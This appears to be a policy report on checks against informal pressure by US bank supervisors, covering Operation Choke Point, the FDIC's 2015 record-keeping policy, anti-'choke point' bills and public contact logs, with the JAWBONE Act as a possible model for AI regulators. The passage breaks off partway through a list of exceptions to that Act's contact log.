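# Record-keeping, delayed disclosure and inspector-general review as checks on informal supervisory pressure

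## How confidential supervision works and how it can be misused

Bank supervision is the ongoing, mostly confidential scrutiny of banks by government agencies. It differs from regulation, which sets general rules, and from enforcement, in which an agency brings a public case against a firm. Three federal agencies do most of the bank supervision in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises state-chartered banks that have not joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined, along with the companies that own banks.

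Supervisors do much of their work by talking to bankers, and nearly everything they write down is kept from the public. An official can therefore pressure a bank for reasons that have no basis in law, and few people outside the agency and the bank will learn of it. Agencies, legislators and critics have tried or proposed several checks: written records, logs of contacts, delayed publication, freedom-of-information suits, inspectors general (watchdogs inside agencies) and congressional access. The record of these checks comes from bank supervision, but the problem is not limited to banking. A government body that supervised AI developers would also hold information worth keeping secret, and its officials could pressure firms informally in the same way.

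### What examiners do

Examiners are the agency employees who inspect banks. They visit each bank every 12 months, or every 18 if it qualifies for the longer cycle. A September 2026 rule may add nearly 200 banks to the longer cycle, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. Examiners assess the bank's financial condition, management and compliance with the law, and specialists review areas such as computer systems and controls against money laundering. Between visits, the agency monitors the bank and decides on its applications to expand.

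The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC’s Role in Operation Choke Point and Supervisory Approach to Institutions* (2015) describes a graduated set of responses available to an examiner who finds a problem. The mildest are a written recommendation in the examination report and "moral suasion", the supervisors' term for persuading a bank to change course without using formal powers. Informal actions, such as a memorandum of understanding with the bank's board, are the next step up. Formal actions include cease-and-desist orders, fines and the removal of bank officers. The public can look up formal orders, but not the milder steps. As of 2015, the FDIC's policies did not formally define moral suasion, although its examiners commonly used it.

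### Why a bank rarely refuses

At the end of an examination, examiners rate the bank under a system called CAMELS, named after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They score each component from 1 (best) to 5, then assign an overall, or composite, score on the same scale. Any score worse than 2 counts as less than satisfactory.

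Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that a bank with a CAMELS rating of 3 can face obstacles to acquisitions, loss of fast-track processing for applications, limits on opening branches in new states, and higher deposit insurance charges. The bank's parent company may also lose the full use of its powers to enter other financial businesses. One adviser quoted by S&P Global called growth plans "nonstarters" for banks rated 4 or 5.

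Management is the most open to judgment of the six scores. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, the interagency body that designs the system, analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and reported that the management score had been the most influential factor in the composite, particularly in recent years (FFIEC, 2026). When scoring management, examiners consider, among other things, how responsive the bank is to supervisors' recommendations, so the official who makes a suggestion also helps to grade the bank on its response. *Shifting Sands in Supervision*, published by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby, accuses examiners of using the management score to dictate what banks do, which the council's figures do not confirm.

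In May 2026 the FFIEC proposed dropping the responsiveness factor and tying bad ratings more closely to material financial risk. It announced final revisions on 4 December (FFIEC, 2026), but it can only recommend them to its member agencies. OCC examiners will keep using the old system until the OCC adopts a new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

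A bank that thinks its rating is unfair has poor remedies. It can appeal within the agency that gave the rating. According to Open Banker's *Litigating Supervisory Ratings*, a federal appeals court accepted in *Builders Bank v. FDIC* that a rating's effect on insurance premiums gives a bank enough of a stake to sue. But the court also thought a rating did not look like a final decision, and courts usually cannot immediately review decisions that are not final. The bank also cannot take its complaint to the press, because the rating is secret.

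Compared with all this, dropping one customer or product usually costs a bank little. In February 2006, FDIC regional directors wrote to the 11 banks under their supervision that still made payday loans, which are small, short-term, high-cost advances against a borrower's next pay. Eight of the letters told the bank to leave the business or explain within 15 days how it would fix its problems, and three told the bank to consider leaving. By August all 11 had stopped. Ten of the letters described real deficiencies, so this was not simple bullying, but the bank whose letter described none also stopped.

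### What the law keeps secret, and how

Confidential supervisory information is the agencies' term for examination reports, ratings, supervisory letters and related records. The Federal Reserve defines it broadly to include any information "derived from, relating to, or contained in" its reports, as the legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown notes in Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information*. Under OCC rules, an examination report stays confidential even after the bank has closed.

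The agencies may release such material when they see fit, but a bank has far less freedom. It may show its rating or letters to its own directors, officers and employees, its parent company and, with conditions, its lawyers and accountants. Without permission, it may not show them to insurers, prospective buyers or private litigants, even under subpoena, according to Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules* (2013), a Federal Reserve publication. The bank, which has the best reason to complain about a supervisor, therefore needs that supervisor's agency to approve disclosure of the evidence.

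Two bodies of law keep supervision confidential. Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets an agency refuse outsiders' requests for anything "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports" that a financial supervisor prepares or uses. The words "related to" extend the exemption well beyond the reports themselves, to letters, memoranda and emails. The exemption does not bar banks from disclosing this material themselves. To prevent that, the agencies have relied on their own rules, backed by the threat of prosecution.

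Congress made it a crime for examiners to disclose what they learn. For everyone else, the threat of prosecution rests on a general statute against stealing government property. *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows*, by Gannon, Steele and Tahyar, traces how the agencies came to rely on that statute. In 1967 the three agencies declared, without explanation, that examination reports were their property. In 1974 the OCC added a reference to the theft statute, again without explanation, and the agencies later extended the property claim to everything covered by Exemption 8. As late as 2019, the OCC reminded all its banks that unauthorised disclosure might bring criminal penalties (OCC, 2019).

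The legal basis for prosecuting people who disclose confidential supervisory material is now weak. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020) the Supreme Court held that federal fraud statutes protect the government as an owner of property, not as a regulator. Prosecutors then dropped a theft case against an FDIC employee who had copied banks' confidential plans for winding themselves up. The trial judge had already found that the FDIC lost nothing but the thumb drives. The threat of prosecution can still discourage disclosure, even if it can't be enforced. In an August rule proposal, the OCC (2026) conceded that its reference to criminal penalties had a "chilling effect", making banks reluctant even to ask for permission to disclose. It proposed to delete the reference and to let banks share confidential material without approval in six situations, such as merger talks. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC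 and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* reports that the FDIC had published a similar proposal in June. Neither proposal would let a bank give its examination report to a newspaper.

### The case for secrecy

Supervisors defend confidentiality mainly because it encourages candour. They argue that banks would admit fewer problems if they expected their admissions to appear in the press, and that examiners who expected publicity would soften the criticism that gets weaknesses fixed. One court that Conti-Brown quotes described supervision as a process of comment and response that depends on communication between bank and agency, and called their relationship "both extensive and informal".

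Bank runs are the more serious worry. The OCC warned that uncontrolled disclosure could drive away a bank's customers, investors and business partners and might lead to a run. The council's review of the ratings system lends this some support, because the academic literature it surveyed finds that ratings contain information about a bank's condition that public accounts do not. If a rating of 4 leaked, depositors would learn something new about the bank and might withdraw their money before it could fix its problems.

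Examination files also hold business plans and other material that rivals could exploit. Gannon and his co-authors harshly criticize the present rules but would still protect trade secrets and matters of national security. According to Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*, the agencies committed in July 2026 to limit how they send and store banks' most sensitive data, to use alternatives such as reading it on the bank's premises, and to tell banks of any compromise within 72 hours.

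These are good reasons for hiding a bank's weaknesses and plans, but weaker reasons for hiding what the supervisor asked the bank to do. Disclosing a request that a sound bank drop a lawful customer would reveal little about the bank's solvency and no trade secrets. The argument from candour still has some force, because examiners who expect their words to become public will speak more guardedly. Gannon and colleagues, who usually disagree with one another about policy, point out that secrecy conceals supervisors who are too close to the banks just as well as it conceals supervisors who pursue political goals of their own. The OCC itself now holds that its rules give too much weight to confidentiality and too little to accountability. Critics propose remedies ranging from releasing old records to abolishing the confidential category altogether.

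### Operation Choke Point

Operation Choke Point was a Justice Department initiative against consumer fraud, which department lawyers proposed in November 2012. It targeted the banks and payment processors that gave fraudulent merchants access to their victims' accounts. Between February and August 2013, the department issued 60 subpoenas, 20 of them to banks the FDIC supervised. Many of the subpoenas enclosed FDIC guidance that named risky types of merchant. The FDIC had also published a list of 30 merchant types it associated with high-risk activity in a 2011 journal article. The list included firearms dealers, tobacco sellers and payday lenders as well as Ponzi schemes. Members of Congress concluded that the government was using banks to cut off lawful businesses it disliked from banking. The House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation’s (FDIC) Involvement in ‘Operation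 Choke Point’* (2014) charged that FDIC officials intended the list to influence banks' decisions and had discussed how to make bankers "get the message". FDIC officials answered that the list only illustrated what the payments industry already considered risky, and that banks had misread it. The agency's inspector general found that the FDIC had played an inconsequential part in the Justice Department's operation but had put real pressure on banks over payday lending.

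A case in the FDIC's Chicago region illustrates this pressure. In October 2012 an examiner noticed that a bank had an unusual volume of returned electronic payments, nearly all from a payday lender whose transactions it processed. Examiners visited in December, found reasonable controls against fraud and recommended some improvements. On a call in February 2013 an FDIC field supervisor told the bank's chief executive that the main concern was reputation, since the lender had an F from the Better Business Bureau. Right after the call, the supervisor emailed a superior that this grade was the most compelling argument available, because the bank was legally entitled to keep the customer. The regional office then wrote to the bank's board that the FDIC generally found "activities related to payday lending" to be unacceptable for an insured bank, although the FDIC's written policy allowed them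 with adequate controls. In June the bank gave in, but protested that it had not been cited for breaking any law and that its own consultant had found no significant risk. The supervisor wrote the next day that "from a legal perspective we don't have much of a position, if any."

### Three ways misuse escapes notice

Informal supervisory pressure can go unchecked because nobody recorded it, because no outsider sees the record, or because an outsider sees the record and does nothing.

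The Chicago supervisor happened to put the legal weakness of the case in emails. Had the supervisor telephoned instead, auditors would have had to rely on people's memories, as they did when examining a senior official's instructions. The Chicago regional director recalled a meeting in late 2010 or early 2011 at which the official told regional directors to make any bank that facilitated payday lending submit a plan for leaving the business. The official denied saying this, and the audit report simply gives both accounts. In 2015 the FDIC began to require written, approved reasons before its staff could tell a bank to close a deposit account. Contact logs also help address the lack of records by showing that a conversation took place.

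Even when a record exists, it may go unread. The bank in the Chicago case could not lawfully publish the letter it received. The FDIC did not centrally track its letters about payment processing, so its Office of Inspector General could not establish how often FDIC staff sent such warnings. In March 2014 a field supervisor in the Atlanta region emailed a bank that a proposed arrangement with an online payday lender would receive "close regulatory scrutiny". The regional director did not learn of the email until September, when staff were searching files to answer a request from Congress. Conti-Brown's Brookings essay describes agency lawyers refusing to give historians even material more than a century old, and agencies deliberately destroying some records. Delayed publication and FOIA suits are attempts to make such records public.

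Access to confidential supervision is not enough to prevent its misuse. State examiners joined the February 2013 call in the Chicago case, and one attended a further meeting in April. Their department later told the auditors that it had no objection to the bank's dealings with the lender, and its own examination report that May did not mention them. Policing the FDIC was not the state's job, which may be enough to explain why its access did not act as a check. Inspectors general and congressional committees do have that job, so their record is a better test of what access achieves. FDIC headquarters could also have intervened. In monthly reports from February to August, the region told two divisional directors in Washington that it expected the bank to end the relationship. Nobody told the Chicago regional director that the letter was out of line with policy until Operation Choke Point was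 in the newspapers.

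## Written records of pressure on banks

The FDIC had no central list of its letters about payment processing for payday lenders, so its Office of Inspector General looked for cases in the monthly status reports that regional directors had sent to Washington over the four years to December 2014. The reports included concerns about such processing at three banks, all in the Chicago region. At least one case was not in them, the Atlanta field supervisor's email of March 2014.

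Conversations left even less of a written record. In *Review of the FDIC Supervisory Approach Toward Banks Servicing “High-Risk List” Merchants*, a letter the FDIC commissioned from the law firm Davis Polk, Wainstein (2020) noted that the agency had kept few written records of examiners' informal talks with banks. Most moral suasion probably took place in those talks. The Atlanta case came to light only because the supervisor repeated points from a phone call in a follow-up email.

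The FDIC's files also left out disagreement among its own staff. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Inquiry into the FDIC’s Supervisory Approach to Refund Anticipation Loans* (2016) covers the agency's campaign against loans that banks make against a taxpayer's expected refund and collect from the refund itself. In 2010 headquarters pressed field staff to lower the ratings of two banks that made these loans, and the field examiners disagreed. Under FDIC policy the agency should have documented their disagreement, and the inspector general had recommended this in an earlier report. The FDIC documented none of the disagreement in one case and only part of it in the other.

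Staff were franker in their emails. About one of the 2010 examinations, they wrote that "there may be other agendas or politics in play" and that one proposed rating "seemed like an enormous stretch". A bank appealing its rating would have seen the examination report but not those emails. The FDIC already had a rule on recording dissent, and staff broke it when their superiors pressured them.

### The FDIC's 2015 policy

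On 28 January 2015 the FDIC sent a public letter to banks and an internal memorandum to its supervisors. In the letter, *Statement on Providing Banking Services* (FIL-5-2015), the agency urged banks to judge customers individually instead of refusing whole categories. It assured them that it neither prohibited nor discouraged service to any lawful customer whose risks a bank could manage. It also gave banks a confidential line to its ombudsman, and contact details for the inspector general, in case examiners ignored the policy.

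The record-keeping rules were in the memorandum. Politico obtained a copy, which the law firm Ballard Spahr summarised, and the inspector general's audit adds further detail. The procedure works like this:

1. Examiners may not use informal suggestions to get a deposit account closed, or to criticise how a bank manages the risks of its deposit accounts.
2. If a criticism falls short of recommending closure, the examiner puts it in the examination report.
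3. If an examiner wants an account closed, the examiner writes down the recommendation, the supervisory grounds for it and any law the examiner believes someone is breaking. Regional office and legal staff then vet it.
4. The regional director approves the recommendation in writing before anyone shows it to the bank or discusses it with the bank.
5. Risk to the bank's reputation cannot be the only ground.
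6. Every quarter, regional directors report all such requests, with the grounds for them, to the heads of the two supervisory divisions and to the FDIC's board.

In the Chicago case of 2013, the field supervisor told the bank's chief executive by phone that a letter urging the bank to drop the payday lender was on its way. The new policy would have forbidden that call. Requiring the regional director's approval would have changed nothing, because the director was the one who wanted the relationship ended. Legal vetting might have stopped the letter, since neither the supervisor nor the director had asked the FDIC's lawyers whether the agency had a case. The limit on reputation risk would have been easy to get around, because the letter also cited third-party, compliance and legal risks.

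The auditors pointed out that the memorandum covered deposit accounts but did not explicitly address loans or other products. This was a large gap, because much of the FDIC's earlier pressure had concerned loans, including payday loans, refund anticipation loans and deposit advances, which share some features of payday loans. In 2012 regional offices discouraged two banks that were considering a deposit advance product, and neither went ahead. The 2015 memorandum would not clearly have required anyone to document that pressure. Even the Chicago bank might have fallen outside the rule on closing accounts, because it stopped processing the lender's payments but kept the lender as a customer for other services. In its press release that day, the FDIC (2015) had promised written notice more broadly, whenever examiners directed a bank to exit a "customer relationship".

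The agency later partly closed the gap. Under a 2016 memorandum that Wainstein describes, staff had to put any communication involving a policy or supervisory recommendation on FDIC letterhead or in an examination report. This requirement is not limited to deposit accounts, although what counts as a recommendation is open to argument.

It is hard to tell how well the 2015 policy worked. The first two quarterly reports, covering the first half of 2015, listed no requests to close an account, although the agency supervised more than 4,000 banks. Examiners may have stopped asking, or such requests may always have been rare. Staff may also have kept asking without writing anything down, which would not show up in reports compiled from written requests. The inspector general thought it was too soon to judge.

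In December 2015 the FDIC also removed the term "moral suasion" from its guidance. This did not satisfy the FDIC Office of Inspector General, which wanted meaningful scrutiny of moral suasion "and its equivalents", along with remedies for banks that suffered abuse.

Some evidence suggests that the public letter changed what banks did. Representative Denny Heck of Washington State told the House in 2017 that the letter had given banks in his state the assurance they needed to start serving state-licensed marijuana businesses. Heck was arguing for a bill to extend the policy to other regulators, so this is an advocate's account.

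### The Financial Institution Customer Protection Act

Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer, a Missouri Republican, sponsored the bill and had proposed a version of it before the FDIC acted. When the agency adopted parts of it, Luetkemeyer called the change "not enough" and reintroduced the bill, according to The Daily Signal's *Congressman Reintroduces Bill to End Operation Choke Point*. Unlike the memorandum, a statute would have bound the other bank regulators, and no future FDIC chairman could have withdrawn it.

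The 2016 Senate version would also have restricted the 1989 law prosecutors had used for Operation Choke Point, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Sens. Cruz, Lee Introduce ABA-Backed Anti-‘Choke Point’ Bill* (2016). Luetkemeyer gave up a similar change to get the 2017 bill to the floor. The House then passed the bill 395 to 2, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House Passes Bill Preventing Future ‘Choke Point’ Efforts* (2017).

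The U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Institution Customer Protection Act of 2017* (2017), in the version that passed, applied to the FDIC, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the regulator of credit unions. It barred them from "formally or informally" requesting or ordering a bank to close a customer's account, or otherwise discouraging a bank from serving a customer, unless they had a valid reason. Reputation risk alone did not qualify.

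Whenever an agency asked or ordered a bank to close an account, even informally, it had to do so in writing and include a justification that identified any law it believed the customer was breaking. If the agency ordered the closure, the bank generally had to pass the justification on to the customer. Each agency also had to tell Congress every year how many accounts it had asked or ordered banks to close, and which legal powers it had relied on.

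The written-record requirement covered less conduct than the ban. An official who discouraged a bank without requesting anything might break the law but would not have to put anything in writing. The annual report had the same limit. It also gave only totals, so Congress could have noticed a sharp rise in the numbers but not that an agency had singled out one disfavoured customer.

Under the bill, an agency's belief that a customer threatened national security, financed terrorism or had certain ties to states such as Iran or North Korea counted as a valid reason for closing an account. Neither the agency nor the bank could then tell the customer why the account had closed. The House Committee on Financial Services (2017), in its report on the bill, summarised the written-justification duty as applying "except in instances of national security", but the bill's text contains no such exception.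 The agency would still have had to write to the bank and include the account in its yearly total, so there would have been a record even when it had to stay secret.

Luetkemeyer told the House that the bill also required agency management to sign off on each request (Congressional Record, 2017). The bill's text has no such requirement, although the FDIC's policy does. The bill would have covered more agencies than the memorandum but required weaker internal controls at each.

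Nobody showed convincingly how much the bill would change. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, expected that the prohibitions would not change what regulators did, but it relied on information from the regulators. Luetkemeyer said that requests to close accounts were "still a significant problem" and described an industry that had lost accounts in at least six states. He offered no evidence that regulators had asked for those closures, and banks also drop customers for their own commercial reasons.

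The Senate sent the 2017 bill to its Banking Committee the next day, and LegiScan lists it as dead. ProPublica's *Bills Similar to S.2790 in Other Congresses* lists new versions that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2019, 2021 and 2023, none of which became law.

More recent efforts have focused on which reasons regulators may use. In March 2025 senators introduced the FIRM Act, which would refocus supervisors on a bank's financial condition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Moves To End "Operation Choke Point" De-Banking With New Bill* (2025). The bill defines reputational risk as the potential for bad publicity, "whether true or not", to harm a bank, for example by driving away customers. In October 2025 the credit union regulator joined the bank regulators in moving away from reputation risk, proposing to write its elimination into its rules, according to the Regulatory Report's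 *operation choke point* page. But banning a reason does not by itself produce a record, because an examiner who can no longer cite reputation in a letter can still mention it on the phone or give no reason.

### A phone call under each rule

Suppose an examiner calls a bank's chief financial officer about a coin dealer that keeps its checking account there. The examiner says that headquarters is "uncomfortable" with the dealer, gives no reason and asks for nothing. A month later the bank closes the account.

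The FDIC's January 2015 memorandum forbids informal suggestions about deposit accounts, and the remark in this call probably counts as one. To comply, the examiner has to put any criticism in the examination report and explain what the bank did wrong. Making the call anyway leaves no written record, so the regional director has nothing to approve and the quarterly report still shows zero. If the dealer had a loan instead of an account, the 2015 memorandum might not apply. The 2016 memorandum could cover the loan, but the examiner could argue that a remark about how headquarters felt was not a recommendation.

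The 2017 bill would probably have made the call unlawful, because the examiner discouraged the bank from keeping a customer and had no valid reason. It would have required a document only if the word "uncomfortable" counted as an informal request. A court might have had to decide that, and the bank would have needed to prove that the call took place. A ban on using reputation risk would help even less, because the examiner gave no reason that anyone could challenge.

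If the examiner instead says "we want that account closed," both the January 2015 memorandum and the bill would clearly require a written request with reasons. An official who wanted to avoid leaving a record would choose the vaguer words, because the bank would understand them just as well.

The bank could create a record by calling the FDIC's ombudsman or the inspector general, but it would have to trust that its complaint would not get back to the people who rate it.

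### Whether writing rules drive pressure into speech

Officials required to put their requests in writing may make them orally instead. The FDIC's history gives this objection some support. In June 2011 an associate director wrote in an internal email that the agency had never publicly barred banks from dealing with payday lenders, "apparently, because of legal considerations". The official added that its guidance and "public posture" made its view clear anyway. FDIC staff therefore already thought the agency could convey some things to banks that it could not state openly.

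The campaign against refund anticipation loans followed a similar course. In late 2009 and early 2010, the FDIC wrote to three banks asking for plans to end the loans. An FDIC lawyer later made abusive threats in meetings and phone calls. The 2015 policy cannot have caused these threats, which came years earlier. Officials had applied their harshest pressure orally when no rule pushed them to, so scrapping the policy would not make them put that pressure in writing.

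Requiring examiners to put their requests in writing also makes misconduct easier to judge. A manager who receives a bank's complaint then only has to establish that the examiner made the request by phone, rather than decide whether the pressure was justified, which may take a long argument about risk.

The rules may still make staff wary of writing anything down, and investigators would then lose their best source. Much of the most revealing evidence about payday lending and refund loans came from casual staff emails, not official letters. The Atlanta region's former director wrote several hostile emails about payday lenders, and a superior in Washington let them pass, believing nobody else would see them.

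Another worry is that examiners will become timid. Consumer and civil rights groups raised this concern about the 2017 bill in the National Consumer Law Center's *Group Letter in Opposition to H.R. 2706*, arguing that it would make it harder for regulators to warn banks about customers who showed signs of fraud or money laundering, and would encourage spurious lawsuits when banks closed accounts. Their concern about fraud was reasonable, since the Justice Department had filed civil cases against three banks as part of Operation Choke Point by July 2015.

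The ban on discouraging banks was more likely to make examiners hesitate than the writing requirement, which covered requests to close accounts but not warnings. An examiner with a hunch about a customer might say nothing until the evidence amounted to a valid reason, and by then the customer might have defrauded more people.

Written criticism can be firm. After visiting the Chicago bank in December 2012, examiners recommended that it tighten its contract with the payday lender, check that the lender kept enough money on deposit, and reduce the number of returned payments. They could have put all of these recommendations in writing under the 2015 policy. According to Wainstein, the FDIC held focus groups in 2018 to find out whether examiners understood the limits on their authority. The focus groups could not show whether these limits had made examiners slower to raise real problems.

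Three remedies could make it harder to avoid a record. Neither the 2015 policy nor the 2017 bill included any of them.

**Banks could keep their own notes.** An officer who writes down an examiner's words on the day of the call creates evidence without the examiner's cooperation. The Chicago bank created a similar record with its protest letter of June 2013. Notes give only one side of a conversation, and secrecy rules limit who may see them. Someone outside the chain of command also has to read them. When one refund-loan bank complained in writing to the FDIC's chairman and board, the managers who looked into the complaint did not describe the lawyer's behaviour fully or accurately.

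**A rule could require examiners to confirm in writing any conversation about a particular customer.** The examiner would send the bank a short summary and copy it to a central file. The duty would apply whatever words the examiner used, so saying "uncomfortable" instead of "close the account" would not avoid it. The Atlanta email shows how useful a written confirmation can be. When the regional director finally saw it, the director contacted the bank and explained that the FDIC did not prohibit payday lending. Had the supervisor copied the email to the regional office in March, the director could have corrected the message six months earlier. The drawback is extra paperwork for many harmless calls.

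**Agencies could treat unrecorded requests as void.** A bank could then ignore them, and the agency could not hold the refusal against it in a rating, an application or an enforcement case. This would give officials a reason to put requests in writing. But a supervisor can punish a refusal and give another reason for it. In the refund-loan inquiry, the FDIC Office of Inspector General found that one downgrade appeared to have been decided before the examination started. The banks' appeals against their ratings then lapsed when the FDIC filed formal enforcement actions. The rule would protect a bank only if someone outside the supervisory team could hear its complaint and overturn the rating. The proposal to stop scoring bank managers on how they respond to recommendations would also help, because it would remove the most direct way to penalise a refusal.

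The duty to confirm looks the most useful of these remedies, particularly if banks also keep notes. If an examiner made a call and sent no confirmation, a bank with a dated note of the call could point to the missing confirmation as a breach, without having to prove that the examiner had asked for anything.

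## Public logs of contacts between officials and companies

A public contact log lets reporters, customers, rival firms and legislators see when officials contact companies. If examiners had to confirm every call in writing, only the bank and the agency would have copies. A case file holds whatever staff thought worth keeping about one firm, and outsiders usually see it only after a complaint or a lawsuit. Officials log every contact of a defined kind in the same format, even if nobody objected to the conversation, so readers can count and compare the entries. A reader might notice that an agency called one company nine times in a month and its competitors once, or that the calls began in the week after a senator's speech.

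A log records much less about any one contact than a good file does. In the FDIC's Chicago case, a log would have had one line each for the February 2013 phone call and the letter that followed, but nothing from the supervisor's candid emails about the agency's weak legal position. Still, an outsider would have known which officials and dates to ask about. US bank regulators publish no log of examiners' calls, so the working examples come from other parts of government.

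### What an entry needs

In the earlier example, an examiner tells a bank that headquarters is "uncomfortable" with a coin dealer. A useful log entry for that call would need the fields below, each of which somebody could omit or distort.

| Field | Who could omit or falsify it | What might expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Date, time and channel | The official, by not logging the call or by using a personal phone | The company's phone records and notes |
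| Everyone present | The official, by leaving out a superior who listened in; the company, by leaving out a lobbyist | Calendars, or the other side's list |
| Who asked for the contact | Either side | The message that arranged it |
| Customer, product or AI model discussed | The official, by writing "general update" | What the company did next |
| What the official asked for | The official, by describing a demand as a discussion | The company's own account |
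| Legal basis | The official or agency lawyers, by citing a very broad statute | Review by a court or inspector general |
| Any consequence mentioned | The official, or a company that fears its supervisor | Often nothing, unless a third person was present |
| Date of the entry and later edits | Whoever runs the database | Time stamps that another body holds |
| Existence of withheld entries | Whoever decides what is secret | Serial numbers, because a missing number shows |

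The official who makes a request usually writes the log's account of it, which is the part outsiders would most want to read. The simplest safeguard is to let the company file its own account beside the official's. This works only if the company is willing to contradict an agency that has power over it. It fails when both sides like the arrangement, for instance when a company drops a customer in return for quick approval of a merger.

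### The White House log of meetings on draft rules

President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 (1993) set up the best-known federal contact log. The log applies to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews agencies' most important draft rules. Companies that dislike a draft often raise their objections with OIRA.

Under the order, only OIRA's head or a designated deputy may take calls and meetings that outsiders request about a rule under review. OIRA must invite the agency that wrote the rule to any such meeting and forward outsiders' written material to that agency within ten working days. It must also keep a public log of the date, participants and subject of every substantive conversation. The log is now a searchable website. A typical entry includes the rule's title, the names and employers of those present, and any documents they brought.

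Researchers have used the log to measure which groups meet with officials. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, counted 1,080 meetings over almost ten years in *Behind Closed Doors at the White House* (2011), with 5,759 appearances by outsiders. About 65 per cent of these appearances were on behalf of regulated industries and 12 per cent on behalf of public interest groups. Researchers could not have made this count from case files, because they would not have known which files to ask for.

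The log has had gaps. In a 2003 report on OIRA's reviews, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, recommended that entries show more clearly which rule a meeting concerned and whom the participants worked for, and OIRA later made that change. The office also found that OIRA applied the order's disclosure rules to its dealings with an agency only after the agency had formally submitted a draft, although OIRA said it could have its greatest influence before then.

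A count based on the log cannot show how many conversations are missing from it. The entries reveal little about what people said, since OIRA generally records the title of the rule as the subject of the meeting. The order binds only OIRA, so a lobbyist who meets with one of the president's economic advisers instead will not appear in OIRA's log.

### Private lobbying while a rule is pending

An *ex parte* contact is a private conversation with a decision-maker about a pending matter. Courts began to demand records of such contacts in rulemaking after a dispute over pay television. In the 1970s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limited the films and sports that pay cable channels could show, and interested companies lobbied the commissioners privately while the rules were pending.

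In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington ordered the commission to list its officials' private conversations with interested parties. The list ran to more than 60 pages and involved nearly every party to the case. It was imprecise, probably because officials compiled it long after the conversations. The court held that once an agency has proposed a rule, the officials deciding on it should refuse to discuss it privately with interested parties. If such a conversation happens anyway, the agency must put a summary in the public file.

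The same court soon retreated from this position. *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) concerned pollution limits for coal-fired power plants, which Environmental Protection Agency officials had discussed with industry, the Senate majority leader and President Carter after the public comment period closed. The court found these discussions lawful. The agency had to put a conversation on file only if it was centrally relevant to the rule, and it could leave out a meeting with the president as long as evidence in the public file supported the rule. The judges conceded that a president might push an agency from one defensible rule to another without any court being able to tell.

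This gap is wider in supervision than in rulemaking. An agency that issues a rule has to publish it with reasons and evidence, which a court can test even if it never learns who spoke to whom. But when a bank drops a customer after hearing from its supervisor, it publishes nothing, so the record of that contact may be the only thing to examine.

The FCC now relies mostly on lobbyists to record their contacts with its officials. In most rulemakings, anyone who lobbies officials in person or by phone must file a notice within two business days, listing who attended and summarising the arguments. Until 2011, companies had to do this only when they presented something new. *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning*, a Techdirt post by the technology writer Mike Masnick, describes the result as a flood of "pointless filings almost no one reads".

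OIRA's log and the FCC's notices both track companies' attempts to influence officials. They are poorly suited to tracking officials' pressure on companies. A company will probably report its own lobbying, because it wants something and its rivals are watching, but it has much less reason to report a threat from its regulator.

### The tax agency's account of disclosures

The Nixon White House sought tax information about its opponents. In 1976 Congress made tax returns confidential and required the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to keep standardised records of what it handed over and of each request, including its date and reason. The IRS reports on these records every year to Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation. The public gets totals for each agency and a general description of the purposes.

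The law thus lets a committee of Congress look into individual requests while taxpayers' names stay secret. But the IRS need not account in this way for some large categories, such as access by Treasury staff who need a return for tax administration and disclosures to someone the taxpayer has chosen. Readers also could not tell from the public totals, which are like the yearly counts in the 2017 banking bill, that an agency had asked for the returns of one critic.

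A 1998 law bars the president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet members from asking the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. The IRS employee who receives such a request, and who has less to hide than the person making it, must report it to the inspector general who oversees the agency.

### The JAWBONE Act

"Jawboning" is informal government pressure on private companies, particularly over speech. The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) would ban coercive jawboning and create a log of officials' contacts with companies about speech. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Ron Wyden introduced it in June. Republican senators Eric Schmitt and Rand Paul had tried before, according to Roll Call's *bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026), but this bill has sponsors from both parties.

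The ban prohibits federal agencies, their officers and their employees, including contractors, consultants and fellows, from coercing or trying to coerce a company into a "content action". It protects broadcasters, providers of AI systems, and providers of "interactive computer services", a legal term that covers social networks and most other websites where users post. For an AI system, a content action means adding, changing or removing information that the system generates or provides, or limiting a person's interaction with it. The ban applies only to lawful, constitutionally protected expression.

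Coercion includes implying that something unfavourable might happen to the company. Courts would consider the official's tone, whether the official's agency regulates the company, whether the message was private, and whether it carried a disclaimer that it had no legal force. They would also consider whether the company then went against its own policies.

The duty to log covers much more than the ban does. Agencies would have to report any communication from an official to one of these companies about how the company handles expression, including its moderation policies. This includes phone calls and polite requests, so an official could not avoid the log by choosing vague words, as the 2017 banking bill might have allowed.

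The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have a year to write standards for the log, including recommendations on recording basic details such as names, employers and dates. Each agency would send its new entries at least every 120 days to a portal run by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. That office would post a searchable description of each communication, summarising the contents and identifying every request for a content action, "whether implied or express". The bill sets no deadline for posting and does not expressly require the public description to name the official.

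The office could black out anything that a FOIA exemption covers, provided it marked the exemption and restored the text once the exemption no longer applied. At least once a year, the chairs and ranking members of the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee would receive the full, unredacted record. These four legislators still would not see everything, because some communications never enter the log:

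- classified information
- communications about child sexual abuse material
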